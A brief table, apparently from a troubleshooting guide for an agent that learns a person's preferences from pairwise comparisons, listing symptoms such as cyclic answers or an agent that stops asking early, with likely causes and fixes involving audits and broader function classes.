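| Cycles run mostly in one direction | Circular preferences, or the wrong link function | Repeat the comparisons, then try a method that allows cycles |
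| Audit answers contradict confident predictions | A class that is too narrow, or changed preferences | Broaden the class and restore discarded functions |
| The agent stops asking unusually early | A class that is too narrow, or a threshold that is too low | Increase the share of audits before trusting the policy |
| The agent never asks less | Nearly equal actions, cycles or very noisy answers | Compare the top candidates directly and accept a near-tie |
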